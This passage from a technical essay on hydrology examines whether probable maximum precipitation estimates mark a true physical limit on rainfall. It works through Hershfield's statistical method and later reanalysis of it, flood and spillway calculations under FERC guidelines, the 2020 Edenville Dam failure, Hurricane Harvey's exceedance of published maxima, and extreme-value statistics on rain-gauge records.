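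The method's great advantage is that it needs only a rain gauge record. Salas and colleagues think storm-based methods probably give better estimates, but note that engineers in many parts of the world lack the data those methods need and design flood works from Hershfield's method alone. Researchers have worked out regional values of K for places including Colombia, India, Austria, Malaysia and Catalonia. Engineers also use statistical estimates to check storm-based ones. Hong Kong's Geotechnical Engineering Office (2017) used one as a benchmark when it updated the territory's four-hour PMP from transposed and maximized storms.

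When Hershfield checked his results against traditional estimates, his were sometimes higher and sometimes lower, occasionally by more than a factor of two. If both methods were estimating the same physical limit, at least one of them must have been far off in those cases.

### Reading K = 15 as a return period

Koutsoyiannis (1999), in *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation*, checked the 2,645 records for signs of an upper limit on K. A graph of K against rarity grew steeper, whereas a limit near 15 should have flattened it and made the highest values cluster just below 15. He concluded that 15 was only the largest value in a finite sample and that more stations would have produced a larger one. He also pointed out that the WMO's 1986 manual, which recommends the method, mentions values of 25 to 30 in the United States and Canada.

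Another weakness of the data is that the highest K came from a station with only 10 to 14 years of readings, while none of the 11 stations with more than 70 years had a K above 6.5. With so few long records, this proves little by itself, but a dozen years is too short to estimate a station's mean and standard deviation well. Koutsoyiannis thought these poor estimates were the most likely reason that some groups of short records had the most extreme values.

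To turn K into a probability, he first had to allow for the different lengths of the records, since a long record has more chances to include a great storm. The largest value in n years stays below some level only if every one of those years does. If the years are independent, then

chance for one year = (chance for n years)^(1/n)

For example, if 99 percent of 50-year records stay below a certain K, the chance of staying below it in any one year is 0.99 to the power 1/50, or 0.9998. A larger value would therefore occur about once in 5,000 years.

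Koutsoyiannis then combined the records and fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, the three-parameter distribution that theory gives for the largest value in a long block of data, such as a year. A GEV distribution has an upper limit only if its shape parameter, ξ, is negative. The fit gave ξ = 0.13, so the fitted distribution has no upper limit. In that distribution, a K of 15 has a return period of roughly 60,000 years.

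An annual chance of 1 in 60,000 that the frequency factor exceeds 15 is compatible with Hershfield's data, which contained no such value in 95,000 station-years. If that is the annual chance and the station-years are independent, the probability of seeing no such value is about 20 percent. For a site whose PMP has a return period of 60,000 years, the chance of a larger rainfall in 100 years is about 0.17 percent.

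The chart of 1965 also has a simple equivalent. Koutsoyiannis found that he could reproduce its 24-hour curve by keeping the return period at 60,000 years and letting the shape parameter fall as the mean rises:

ξ = 0.183 − 0.00049 × mean (in mm)

At a station where the wettest day of the year averages 200 mm, this gives ξ = 0.085 and a K of about 12. For Athens it gives ξ = 0.160. When he fitted the distribution directly to the Athens record, without Hershfield's data, one standard method gave nearly the same value, 0.161, and another gave 0.185. The higher value raises the estimated 60,000-year rainfall from about 430 mm to about 490 mm.

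The figure of 60,000 years is therefore only approximate. It also assumes that stations in very different climates share one distribution after Hershfield's scaling. When Koutsoyiannis simulated records whose shape parameters varied from station to station, the return period of K = 15 ranged from about 28,500 to 93,400 years, depending on the average shape parameter and on how he calculated K. The reanalysis shows no evidence of a limit in Hershfield's records, but a curve that rises through all the available data could still level off beyond them.

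Even so, his reading of the number is more useful. An engineer in Athens can keep the design depth of a little over 420 mm, but call it the 60,000-year rainfall instead of the maximum, and use the same curve to find the depth for any rarer or more common event.

### The probability of breaking an envelope

This treatment applies to any envelope, not only Hershfield's. The National Academies note that Castellarin and colleagues in 2005 and Vogel and colleagues in 2007 asked how likely a future event is to exceed such curves, instead of whether the curves mark a limit. The simplest version doesn't require a fitted distribution. If 95,000 past values and one new value are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1 in 95,001 chance of setting the record.

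One storm can hit several rain gauges, so their records aren't independent. A dense network can therefore make an envelope look better tested than it is. If Hershfield's 95,000 station-years held only as much information as 20,000 independent ones, the estimated chance of exceeding the envelope at a given station would rise to about 1 in 20,000 a year.

An envelope is much more likely to be exceeded somewhere than at one particular site. If 1,000 similar, independent gauges each have 50 years of readings, and the envelope is drawn exactly at the largest value recorded, a particular gauge has a chance of about 1 in 50,000 of exceeding it next year. The chance that at least one gauge does so is 1 in 51, because next year is as likely as any of the previous 50 to bring the network's largest value. Engineers should therefore expect to hear of envelopes being exceeded fairly often, even when the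 risk at each dam is very low.

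## From maximum rainfall to maximum flood to spillway

A spillway has to carry a flow of water, so engineers must convert the PMP, a depth of rain, into the probable maximum flood (PMF). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates private hydroelectric dams in the United States. *Determination of the Probable Maximum Flood* (2001), a chapter in its engineering guidelines, defines the PMF as the flood from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions that are "reasonably possible" in the basin. Engineers therefore have to decide which soil, snow and lake conditions are reasonably possible, and these decisions can matter as much as the rain.

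### Choosing the conditions

Engineers first place the storm over the basin. In the eastern United States they use a standard pattern of nested ellipses, with the heaviest rain in the middle, and rotate it to maximize the rain that falls inside the watershed. They try several positions because a storm over the middle of the basin usually produces the most water, while one closer to the dam may produce a higher peak flow and lake level. They also choose the order in which heavier and lighter rain falls. The FERC guidelines put the heaviest six hours between one half and two thirds of the way through the storm, because the ground would absorb more of an early burst.

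Next, the engineers subtract the water that soaks in. Under the guidelines, they assume the soil is already saturated and absorbs water only at its minimum rate, which ranges from about 0.3 inches an hour for deep sand to almost nothing for heavy clay. Where records exist, engineers check the model against past floods, but a flood much smaller than the PMF can mislead them. Suppose 30 percent of a basin absorbs half an inch an hour and the rest absorbs 4 inches an hour. If 1 inch falls in an hour, only the less absorbent land produces runoff, which averages 0.15 inches over the whole basin. An engineer would infer that the basin absorbs 0.85 inches an hour and predict 3.15 inches of runoff from 4 inches of rain in an hour, but the actual runoff would be 1.05 inches.

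If snow could be on the ground in the storm's season, the guidelines add the melt from a 100-year snowpack. They also treat wetlands and many open soils as impervious in the cold months, because wet ground can freeze into a solid layer. Forest soils usually keep absorbing water.

Engineers convert runoff into river flow with a unit hydrograph, a graph of the flow over time that one inch of runoff from the whole basin would produce. Sherman, who introduced the idea in 1932, assumed that flow is proportional to runoff, so ten inches would produce ten times the flow at every moment. Engineers have to rely on this assumption because they calibrate the graph on floods far smaller than the PMF.

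The last choice is the level of the lake when the flood arrives. Engineers may start it at its highest normal level, or simulate a 100-year storm that ends three days before the PMP and use the resulting level. They can't assume that operators will lower the lake in advance unless this is already normal practice. Under the guidelines, they also assume that no upstream dam fails.

### A small example

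Consider a basin of 100 square kilometres with a 24-hour PMP of 530 mm, of which 360 mm falls in the wettest six hours. The soil absorbs 4 mm an hour. Sixty percent of the runoff from each six-hour period reaches the lake in the same period, 30 percent in the next and 10 percent in the one after. The lake covers 4 square kilometres, and the spillway can release up to 10 million cubic metres in six hours, or about 460 cubic metres per second.

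| Hours | Rain (mm) | Runoff (mm) | Inflow (million m³) | Outflow (million m³) | Lake above normal at end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 30 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6–12 | 90 | 66 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 12–18 | 360 | 336 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| 18–24 | 50 | 26 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| 24–30 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 30–36 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 0 |

In the third period, 336 mm of runoff amounts to 33.6 million cubic metres of water. About 20.2 million reaches the lake within the period, and water from the earlier rain brings the inflow to 22.2 million. The spillway releases 10 million, and the remaining 12.2 million raises the lake by 3.1 metres, to a peak of 3.6 metres above its normal level. If the crest of the dam is 4 metres above the normal level, the dam passes the flood with 0.4 metres to spare for waves. Real spillways release more as the lake rises, and engineers calculate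 in much shorter steps, but they also work out the lake's rise from the difference between inflow and outflow.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change | Peak level (m) | Overtops the 4 m crest? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | No |
| 10 percent more rain | 4.6 | Yes |
| Frozen ground that absorbs nothing | 4.8 | Yes |
| Soil that absorbs 10 mm an hour | 2.2 | No |
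| Spillway that releases 27 percent less | 5.0 | Yes |

Ten percent more rain raises the lake's peak by 27 percent, because the soil and the spillway take no more water than before and the extra stays in the lake. A percentage error in the PMP can therefore produce a larger percentage error in the peak. The lake's starting level matters little here, because the spillway would drain an extra metre of water before the heaviest rain. A smaller spillway on a larger lake could not drain it in time.

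### How cautious and careless choices add up

A series of cautious assumptions can make the PMF much rarer than the PMP. Suppose the PMP at some site has an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, and the engineer assumes that it falls on a snowpack exceeded in only 1 year in 100. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 10 million years. Also assuming a full lake and the worst possible storm position makes the combination rarer still. The flood itself is somewhat less rare than this multiplication implies, because heavier rain on less snow could produce the same flow.

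Some combinations may be impossible, because the heaviest rain and the deepest snow tend to come in different seasons. The FERC guidelines are meant to avoid what they call "compounding of conservatism", which helps explain why they specify a 100-year snowpack instead of the deepest one imaginable, and PMP values that match the season. But they leave many choices to the engineer, and two careful engineers can still arrive at floods of very different rarity.

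Optimistic choices have the opposite effect. In the example, an engineer who believed that the soil absorbed 10 mm an hour would expect the lake to peak at 2.2 metres and might build the dam lower. On frozen ground, a storm with less than three quarters of the PMP would raise the lake to the same level. A storm much more common than the PMP could therefore overtop a dam that nominally met the PMF standard.

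### Who has to meet the standard

Regulators set the design flood mainly by a dam's size and hazard class. Significant-hazard dams rank below high-hazard dams because their failure would probably kill nobody, but it would cause economic or environmental damage or cut off essential services. All other dams are low-hazard. FERC's *Probabilistic Flood Hazard Analysis* (2020) describes the PMF as the traditional level of protection, and FERC has required high-hazard dams to pass it without overtopping. At reactor sites, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks that a flood can't disable the equipment needed for a safe shutdown. It reviews the same steps from rain to water level and adds wind-driven waves.

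Federal guidance cited in *Extreme floods do occur*, an online lesson for dam engineers, allows a smaller design flood if the dam's failure during that flood would add little to the damage downstream, or if a detailed risk assessment supports it. The reasoning behind the first condition is that a dam's failure may make no difference when the valley is already deep under water.

State rules vary more. The National Academies report that states use either a fraction of the PMP or a rainfall of stated frequency for significant-hazard dams, and that some states accept fractions even for high-hazard dams. The Federal Emergency Management Agency discourages this practice. The PMP has no probability attached, so a fraction of it has no known probability either.

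Michigan is one of the few states that require high-hazard dams to pass only a "half PMF", which it defines as the flood from half the PMP. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*, put this flood at about 40 percent of the full PMF for Edenville Dam. Half the rain produces less than half the flood because the soil absorbs a similar amount from either storm. In the worked example, half the PMP produces 41 percent of the runoff from the full PMP, and the spillway passes it without the lake rising. In Michigan, dams under 40 feet high have to pass only the 200-year flood.

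Regulators disagree about the full standard. In a federal survey published in 2012, only 51 percent of state and federal dam regulators considered the PMP or PMF a reasonable criterion for high-hazard dams. One reason for their doubts is the cost. At Edenville, engineers proposed lowering the sills of all six spillway gates by 13 feet, which would have raised the capacity above their PMF estimate at the time. They estimated that the work would cost $5 million to $10 million. The owner's four dams brought in about $2 million a year, and by the owner's figures only about $68,000 of that remained after expenses, loan payments and improvements.

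The problem extends well beyond Michigan. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials has estimated that repairing and upgrading more than 15,000 nonfederal high-hazard dams would cost about $24 billion, or roughly $1.6 million each. That figure includes other work as well as larger spillways.

### Edenville Dam

Edenville Dam was an earth embankment on the Tittabawassee River in central Michigan, built in the 1920s to generate electricity. Engineers had known since 1978 that its spillways could not pass the PMF, but they disagreed about how large the PMF was. A 1978 study estimated it at 125,500 cubic feet per second. A 1991 study, which assumed that the soil absorbed water readily, estimated it at 56,200, and later estimates fell in between. Most estimates of spillway capacity were between 20,000 and 30,000 cubic feet per second, far below even the lowest PMF estimate.

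FERC pressed successive owners of the Edenville dam for years to enlarge its spillways, and they replied that they couldn't afford it. In September 2018 FERC revoked the dam's licence, which did not make the dam safer. The owner could no longer sell power from Edenville, which had earned more than half the revenue of its four dams, and the dam passed to state regulators with a weaker standard. AP (2026) reported that a Michigan judge, in clearing the state of liability for what followed, wrote that it had "received by default" a dam with inadequate spillway capacity.

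On 18 May 2020, about 4 inches of rain fell on the basin in 18 hours. The 1978 study had assumed about 22 inches in 24 hours for the PMP. France and colleagues, whom FERC hired to investigate, estimated that a storm of this size occurs every 25 to 50 years, but a flood of this size every 100 to 200 years. They believe that cold nights had partly frozen the ground in the swamps and wetlands, and that earlier rain had then saturated it. About 35 percent of the rain ran off. In the September 1986 flood, much more rain had fallen, but only about 12 percent ran off and the lake rose by half a foot.

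This time the lake rose 5.5 feet above its normal level, 3 feet higher than ever before. It was still at least a foot below the crest on 19 May when a section of the embankment collapsed in less than 10 seconds. The investigators concluded that static liquefaction caused the collapse. In static liquefaction, loose, saturated sand suddenly loses its strength without an earthquake. The builders had not compacted the sand as the specifications required and had made the slope too steep.

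A spillway big enough for the PMF would almost certainly have prevented the failure, because it would have kept the lake lower. But the embankment would have remained weak, and a larger flood could still have brought it down. The investigators thought that a flatter slope or a buttress of extra fill would probably have saved the dam, and that the owners could have afforded it. The owners had already strengthened other parts of the dam this way. But engineers had analysed the stability of only two cross-sections along 6,000 feet of embankment, and the section that failed was not one of them. Meeting the PMF standard protects a dam against overtopping, which causes about 34 percent of dam failures in the United States, but it offers much less assurance against the other causes.

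The standard also drew attention away from smaller floods. Engineers treated the PMF as a test that the dam either passed or failed, and didn't study how often the lake might reach the crest. After the dam failed, consultants calculated that with the gates open about 9 feet, it could have passed a 200-year flood with about an inch to spare. But the gates had opened only about 7 feet, because operators thought the equipment for raising them further was unsafe. The annual chance of overtopping was therefore greater than 1 in 200, or more than 22 percent over 50 years. A safety review in 2005 had noted that the dam could pass roughly a 200-year flood, but counted this as a reason to think overtopping less likely.

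The water from Edenville overtopped and destroyed Sanford Dam downstream within about three hours. Engineers had known that this would almost certainly happen if Edenville failed, but a PMF calculation for Sanford under the FERC guidelines would have assumed that Edenville held. Nobody died, largely because the county's emergency manager had distrusted the reports from the dam and started evacuations the night before.

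## Storms that exceeded the published maximum

The rain that led to the Edenville failure was less than a fifth of the 1978 PMP estimate for the basin. Other storms have come much closer to the published maximum, and in 2017 Hurricane Harvey exceeded it in Texas by a few percent. Some engineers concluded that the method needs improving, while others thought Harvey had confirmed it. They disagree partly about what counts as exceeding the maximum.

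### Comparing like with like

A storm exceeds a PMP estimate only if its average rainfall over the same duration and area is greater than the estimate. The smallest area on the 1978 federal maps in Hydrometeorological Report 51, which covers the eastern United States, is 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). Rain at the centre of a storm is heavier than the average over the surrounding 10 square miles, so a single gauge or bucket can collect more than the PMP while the average stays below it.

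In NOAA's *Comparison of Generalized Estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation With Greatest Observed Rainfalls* (1980), meteorologists John Riedel and Louis Schreiner reported two storms in which rainfall at one point exceeded the federal six-hour PMP for 10 square miles. At Smethport in 1942, at least 30.8 inches fell at one point in four and a half hours, about a fifth more than the PMP. The six-hour average over 10 square miles was 24.7 inches, or 97 percent of the PMP. At Cherry Creek, Colorado, in 1935, 24 inches fell at one point in less than six hours, about 4 percent above the PMP, but the average over 10 square miles was 89 percent of it.

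A fair comparison also uses the estimate in force when the storm struck, since analysts may have raised later estimates because of that storm. The eastern estimates rose 10 to 30 percent between 1947 and 1978, so a storm that exceeded the 1947 estimate by 5 percent would reach only 81 to 95 percent of the 1978 estimate, and a list compiled today would show it as close to the maximum but below it.

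The rain must also be measured accurately enough to support a claim that a storm exceeded the maximum. The National Hurricane Center removed two erroneous rainfall readings from *Hurricane Helene* (2025) after publishing the report, and one removal changed the highest total for Tennessee. *How Much Did It Really Rain During Harvey?* (Nielsen-Gammon, Bokn and colleagues, 2019) combined radar data with readings from official gauges, volunteers and private citizens. The study ran the data through two analysis programs and varied the weight given to each network to see how much the totals changed. Such checks matter when the claimed exceedance is only 2 or 3 percent.

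### Hurricane Harvey

Hurricane Harvey reached Texas in late August 2017 and stayed near the coast for several days. According to NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina, an average of 612 mm fell over 50,000 square kilometres, by far the most on record for an area of that size in the contiguous United States.

*Hurricane Harvey Highlights the Challenge of Estimating Probable Maximum Precipitation*, by Kao, DeNeale and Watson of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compares the storm with the PMP estimates in Report 51. The researchers moved ellipses of different shapes and orientations across hourly rainfall maps, which they checked against gauge readings, to find the heaviest average rainfall. Over three days, Harvey exceeded the PMP by 3 percent for an area of 5,000 square miles and by 2 percent for 10,000 square miles. These figures are for the rain that fell, without any increase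 for moisture. The researchers concluded that engineers should not consider PMP estimates overly conservative.

*Hurricane Harvey* (Kappel and Hultstrand, 2018) compares Harvey's rainfall with the PMP estimates for Texas that Applied Weather Associates had completed eleven months before the storm. Kappel and Hultstrand work for that consultancy, so they were judging their own firm's estimates. They first maximized Harvey's moisture, which added very little rain because the air was already nearly as moist as they thought possible. They give the factor as 1.02 in their text and 1.04 in their calculations. The maximized storm exceeded the PMP only for an area of 20,000 square miles, by 0.6 percent in 96 hours and 4.4 percent in 120 hours. Without the maximization, the 96-hour rain was 1 to 3 percent below the PMP and the 120-hour rain was at most about 2 percent above it.

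Kappel and Hultstrand concluded that Harvey's rainfall had reached the PMP and confirmed the Texas study. But they also reported that it was significantly larger than the study's PMP for tropical storms. That estimate was therefore too low, and the analysts raised it after Harvey. The study's overall estimates mostly held because storms of other types had already set higher values.

In both comparisons, Harvey was within a few percent of the published maximum, so the disagreement is mostly about what "maximum" means. Kappel and Hultstrand call PMP a theoretical upper limit, but they also give it an annual probability of one in a million or less and write that PMP events "can and do occur". Tye Parzybok, who worked on the same Texas study, told the Houston Chronicle (*Harvey and storms to come raise worries about dam safety*) that the PMP amount "should never be reached". Kappel and Hultstrand's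 probabilities are also hard to reconcile. They preliminarily estimated Harvey's annual probability at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, which makes it more likely than a PMP storm. If so, a true PMP should have been larger than Harvey.

Harvey differed from earlier storms on that coast mainly in how long it lasted. Storms in 1979 and 2001 each dropped more than 40 inches in about a day but ended soon afterwards, while Harvey continued for about five days. Moisture maximization does not lengthen a storm, so it could not have turned either earlier storm into Harvey. For large areas and long durations in Texas, the catalogue apparently had no storm with a nearly perfect mechanism.

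Harvey exceeded the PMP but did little harm to dams. Texas officials contacted the owners of 340 dams in the affected area and found that no high-hazard dam had failed or overtopped. Four dams that the legislature had exempted from state rules did fail. Kappel and Hultstrand credit good design and maintenance, "as well as luck". Another likely reason is that a dam with a small catchment is most at risk from a few hours of intense rain over a few square miles, and Harvey did not exceed the PMP at that scale. Many owners of small dams said that a storm in April 2016, which dropped more than 17 inches in a few hours, had been more serious.

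At the Addicks and Barker reservoirs, which protect Houston, the dams held, but the water rose to record levels. According to *Extreme floods do occur*, operators had to choose between flooding homes upstream and releasing water into communities downstream that had already flooded.

### Gamede, Helene and Ida

The table compares Harvey and two other storms with maxima that predate them. The maximum for Cyclone Gamede comes from the world-record rainfall curve, and the others come from Report 51.

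| Storm | Duration | Area | Rain (mm) | Published maximum (mm) | Rain as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, 2017 | 72 hours | 5,000 sq mi | 805 | 780 | 103% |
| Harvey, 2017 | 72 hours | 10,000 sq mi | 686 | 673 | 102% |
| Gamede, 2007 | 72 hours | one gauge | 3,929 | 3,245 | 121% |
| Helene, 2024 | 48 hours | one gauge, against PMP for 10 sq mi | 787 | 1,092 | 72% |
| Helene, 2024 | 48 hours | 20,000 sq mi | 305 | 356–381 | 80–86% |

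Gamede set its record on the island of La Réunion in February 2007. Landsea's *What are the largest rainfalls associated with tropical cyclones?* attributes the island's many rainfall records partly to its mountains and partly to the tendency of cyclones to change direction nearby. Gamede approached the island twice. The previous three-day record, 3,240 mm from Cyclone Hyacinthe in 1980, was only 5 mm below the curve, so a slightly larger total would exceed the curve. Gamede's rain does not count as exceeding a PMP estimate, though, because the curve describes past world records and is not adjusted for how much worse those storms could have been.

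Helene is the clearest case of an extreme storm that stayed below the estimates. Its rain along the eastern Appalachians was well beyond the 1,000-year level but "somewhat short" of the PMP in Report 51, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. Consultants' estimates for several eastern states are well below the federal ones, so a storm could exceed them more easily. At the wettest gauge, Helene's rain would have exceeded any estimate more than 28 percent below the federal value.

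Kappel and Venticinque (2025), in *Analysis of Historic Rainfall from Hurricane Helene*, report that Helene's rainfall did not exceed the PMP estimates in regional studies their firm had completed without data from the storm. The storm averaged more than 30 inches over 10 square miles in 48 hours. This was often the largest tropical rainfall on record in the region for that area and duration, but other types of storm had produced higher values. They take this as evidence that the storm-based method is useful. A severe storm did not exceed the lower estimates, but it would not have exceeded estimates that were far too high either.

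Ida's short bursts of rain in 2021 were comparable to PMP, which puts them close to the maximum but does not establish an exceedance.

Dam failures are even weaker evidence that a storm exceeded the published maximum, because a dam can fail in a flood far smaller than the probable maximum flood (PMF), as Edenville did. *Extreme floods do occur* links to a case study of Banqiao Dam in Henan, China, which failed in August 1975, but that failure alone does not show that the storm exceeded the maximum.

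### Counting the near misses

Near misses are much more common than exceedances, and engineers sometimes cite them as evidence that PMP estimates are realistic. In the most systematic count, Riedel and Schreiner compared storms east of the 105th meridian with the PMP for six areas and five durations. Of about 675 storms, 177 reached at least half the PMP for at least one combination of area and duration. West of the Continental Divide, where they made fewer comparisons, 66 of 139 storms did.

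They also counted the rainfalls that reached higher shares of the PMP, for areas of 10 square miles and durations of 6 and 24 hours. Many of these rainfalls were measured at single points, and a storm counts twice if it qualifies at both durations.

| Share of PMP reached | East of the 105th meridian | West of the Continental Divide |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 59 | 77 |
| At least 60% | 32 | 39 |
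| At least 70% | 19 | 13 |
| At least 80% | 7 | 4 |
| At least 90% | 3 | 0 |

The estimates are not absurdly high, since storms in roughly a century of records had several times produced more than 80 percent of the supposed maximum. Storms that fall short of the maximum can also be deadly. In June 1972, thunderstorms over the Black Hills of South Dakota produced about 90 percent of the then-current PMP for six hours and 10 square miles. The flood killed an estimated 238 people and destroyed Canyon Lake Dam.

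The counts are much weaker evidence about whether rainfall has a limit. The number of storms falls as the share of the PMP approaches 100 percent, but it would fall even without a limit, because larger storms are rarer. Analysts had also set the PMP by adjusting some of the same storms upwards. The Smethport storm reached 97 percent of the PMP for 10 square miles largely because analysts had used that storm to set the estimate and thought its moisture was already close to the maximum. The percentage is therefore little evidence of how close the storm came to a natural limit.

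The number of near misses also depends on how thoroughly people surveyed past storms. NOAA attributed the smaller number of eastern cases at the 50 percent level to surveys that had found a few exceptional rainfalls. Transposing those storms to other locations put the PMP far above most other storms. Western states had far fewer surveys. A region may have few near misses because its PMP is cautious or because somebody measured one extraordinary storm there.

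The eastern counts also suggest that an exceedance was most likely over large areas, where the PMP estimates were closer to what storms had already produced. For three-day rain, 25 storms had reached half the PMP at 10 square miles, compared with 49 at 5,000 square miles and 45 at 10,000. The two larger areas were the ones at which Harvey exceeded the three-day PMP in 2017.

### What an exceedance proves

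Defenders of PMP can correctly reply that an exceedance shows an estimate was too low without disproving that a limit exists. If the estimate was 780 mm and 805 mm fell, any true maximum must be at least 805 mm. Kappel and Hultstrand therefore call for analysts to update the estimates as new storms occur. Kao and colleagues are more critical of the method but also want Harvey's data included.

Analysts could respond to each exceedance by raising the published maximum, so no storm could ever count against the claim that a maximum exists. But engineers need a particular number that storms are very unlikely to exceed, and an exceedance is evidence against that number even if it doesn't disprove that a limit exists.

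Counting revisions would not reveal whether rainfall has a limit either. Suppose analysts have 50 years of independent measurements from an unchanging climate and raise the estimated maximum to match each new record. By the same reasoning as for envelopes, they should expect to revise it about 1.1 times over the next 100 years, whether or not rainfall has a limit. PMP estimates include a margin above the record, so exceedances should be less frequent, but counting them would still not show whether a limit exists.

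Kappel and Hultstrand took Harvey as confirmation of the method because its rainfall reached the PMP, and they treated the small exceedances as a reason to update the PMP. Kappel and Venticinque took Helene as support because its rainfall stayed below the PMP. Each argument is reasonable alone, but if both outcomes support the method, it is unclear what result would count against it.

A fairer test would fix the estimates first and state in advance how often storms should exceed them. By that standard, Report 51 has been a fairly good engineering guide. Its estimates were 39 years old when Harvey struck, and the storm exceeded them by no more than 3 percent in the Oak Ridge comparison, which is within the uncertainty of most PMP estimates. But this doesn't show that the true limit is close, since an ordinary record can also exceed the previous one by 3 percent.

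The maximum may also have risen since analysts estimated it. *Hurricane Harvey highlights* (2019), the Oak Ridge team's journal article, reports that annual maximum moisture and dew point have risen along the Gulf Coast since 1949. An estimate could therefore have been right in 1978 and too low by 2017. This explanation is a better defence than revising the number after every exceedance, because it leads to a prediction that others can check. It also means engineers can't treat a published maximum as permanent.

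A later storm could still exceed an estimate revised after Harvey. Where Harvey alone sets the new maximum, the moisture adjustment puts the estimate only 2 to 4 percent above the rain that fell. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Impacts of urbanization, antecedent rainfall event, and cyclone tracks on extreme floods*, give some reason to think this margin is too small. They modelled Harvey on the most damaging track consistent with earlier forecasts, which the National Academies describe as a slower one. Total inflow would have been 37 percent greater at one of Houston's two main reservoirs and 49 percent greater at the other, and their peak levels would have been 1.06 and 1.37 metres higher. The storm's maximum rainfall would not necessarily have risen by the same percentages, because a new track can also increase inflow by moving the heaviest rain over a reservoir's catchment.

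*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a similarly wide range from StormGen, a model that generates possible continuations of a storm. Given one hour of Harvey's rainfall from around landfall, the model produced 64 continuations. Over a 546-square-kilometre area north of downtown Houston, the median rainfall for the next 24 hours was 268 mm, with a 1 in 10 chance of more than about 460 mm. Some of this spread arises because one hour of rainfall gives little information about a storm. The model also produced larger areas of very heavy rain than Harvey did. Both studies suggest that changes in a storm's path and duration can affect rainfall totals much more than the last few percent of moisture, though neither gives a new maximum.

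## Whether data can reveal an upper limit

Hydrologists can't tell whether rainfall has a limit by counting exceedances, so they look for signs that the hazard curve levels off. Koutsoyiannis found none when he fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to Hershfield's records, but few of those records were long. Later surveys used more records, and longer ones.

### Three kinds of tail

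The GEV distribution gives the probability that the largest rainfall in a year stays below a depth z:

F(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location parameter μ shifts the curve towards larger or smaller depths, and the scale parameter σ stretches it. The shape parameter ξ decides whether there is an upper limit. If ξ is negative, the term in square brackets shrinks as z grows, and it reaches zero at

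upper endpoint = μ − σ/ξ

At that depth the probability F(z) reaches 1, so no year can bring more rain (the reversed Weibull type). If ξ is positive, the bracket never reaches zero as z grows, so there is no limit (the Fréchet type). At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}, the Gumbel type. It also has no limit, but very large values are much rarer than under the Fréchet type.

To find the depth with an annual exceedance probability p, one solves the formula for z:

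z = μ − (σ/ξ) × [1 − (−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ)]

The table applies this to a site where μ is 100 mm and σ is 30 mm. Only the shape parameter changes from row to row.

| ξ | 100-year depth (mm) | 10,000-year depth (mm) | Million-year depth (mm) | Upper endpoint (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 190 | 226 | 241 | 250 |
| −0.1 | 211 | 281 | 325 | 400 |
| −0.05 | 223 | 321 | 399 | 700 |
| 0 | 238 | 376 | 514 | none |
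| +0.1 | 275 | 554 | 994 | none |

When ξ is 0, the 10,000-year depth is 138 mm greater than the 100-year depth, and the million-year depth is another 138 mm greater. Fuller's 1913 flood formula also gives equal increases over these two steps. When ξ is −0.1, the increases are 70 mm and then 44 mm. When ξ is +0.1, they are 278 mm and then 441 mm.

The endpoint is far more sensitive to ξ than any other number in the table. Moving ξ from −0.1 to −0.05 raises the 10,000-year depth by 14 percent but the endpoint by 75 percent. The contrast grows as ξ approaches zero. At ξ = −0.01, the endpoint is 3,100 mm and the 10,000-year depth is 364 mm. Moving ξ from −0.01 to zero removes the endpoint altogether but adds only 12 mm to the 10,000-year depth. The National Academies made the same comparison for daily rainfall at Berkeley, California, and reported that the curves behave similarly elsewhere in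 the United States.

### How many years it would take

To tell whether a site has a limit, an engineer therefore needs to know ξ very precisely, but yearly records contain little information about it. In the example, the 100-year depths for ξ = −0.05 and ξ = 0 differ by only 15 mm, and a century of readings will contain about one value as large as the 100-year depth.

In the best case, where the years are independent and follow the GEV distribution exactly, a maximum likelihood estimate of ξ from n years of data has a standard error of about 0.7/√n when ξ is near zero. That is 0.10 for 50 years and 0.07 for 100 years. Reducing it to 0.025, half the gap between −0.05 and 0, would take nearly 800 years of data. Even then, the usual significance test would distinguish a true value of −0.05 from 0 only about half the time.

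Suppose 100 years of data give a shape parameter estimate of −0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.09. The lower value implies an upper endpoint of 258 mm at the site, while the higher value implies no endpoint. The range for the 10,000-year depth is finite, about 230 to 530 mm, though still uncomfortable for a designer. These figures hold μ and σ fixed, and uncertainty in those would widen the range.

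Hydrologists can get more data by pooling gauges, as NOAA does for its rainfall frequency maps. Fifty independent gauges with 50 years each would supply 2,500 station-years and cut the standard error of ξ to 0.014, enough to distinguish −0.05 from 0. But neighbouring gauges aren't independent, and distant ones may have different values of ξ. Pooling also estimates ξ for a typical gauge, so it could miss a place where rainfall does have a limit.

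### What the rain gauges show

In 2013 Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, fitted the GEV distribution to the wettest day of each year at 15,137 stations around the world, with 40 to 163 years of data each. The estimates of ξ ranged from −0.59 to 0.76 and averaged 0.09. About 80 percent were positive. The spread says little by itself, since short records would scatter widely even if every station had the same ξ. The more useful result is how the estimates changed with the length of the record:

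| Record length (years) | Stations | Average ξ | Standard deviation | Share with positive ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 | 1,161 | 0.077 | 0.141 | 72% |
| 61–70 | 3,972 | 0.089 | 0.124 | 78% |
| 81–90 | 1,134 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 85% |
| 101–110 | 1,132 | 0.110 | 0.096 | 88% |
| 121 or more | 480 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 91% |

Apparent limits on rainfall become less common as station records get longer, and none of the 16 records longer than 140 years gave a negative estimate. If rainfall had a detectable limit at many stations, longer records should confirm it there.

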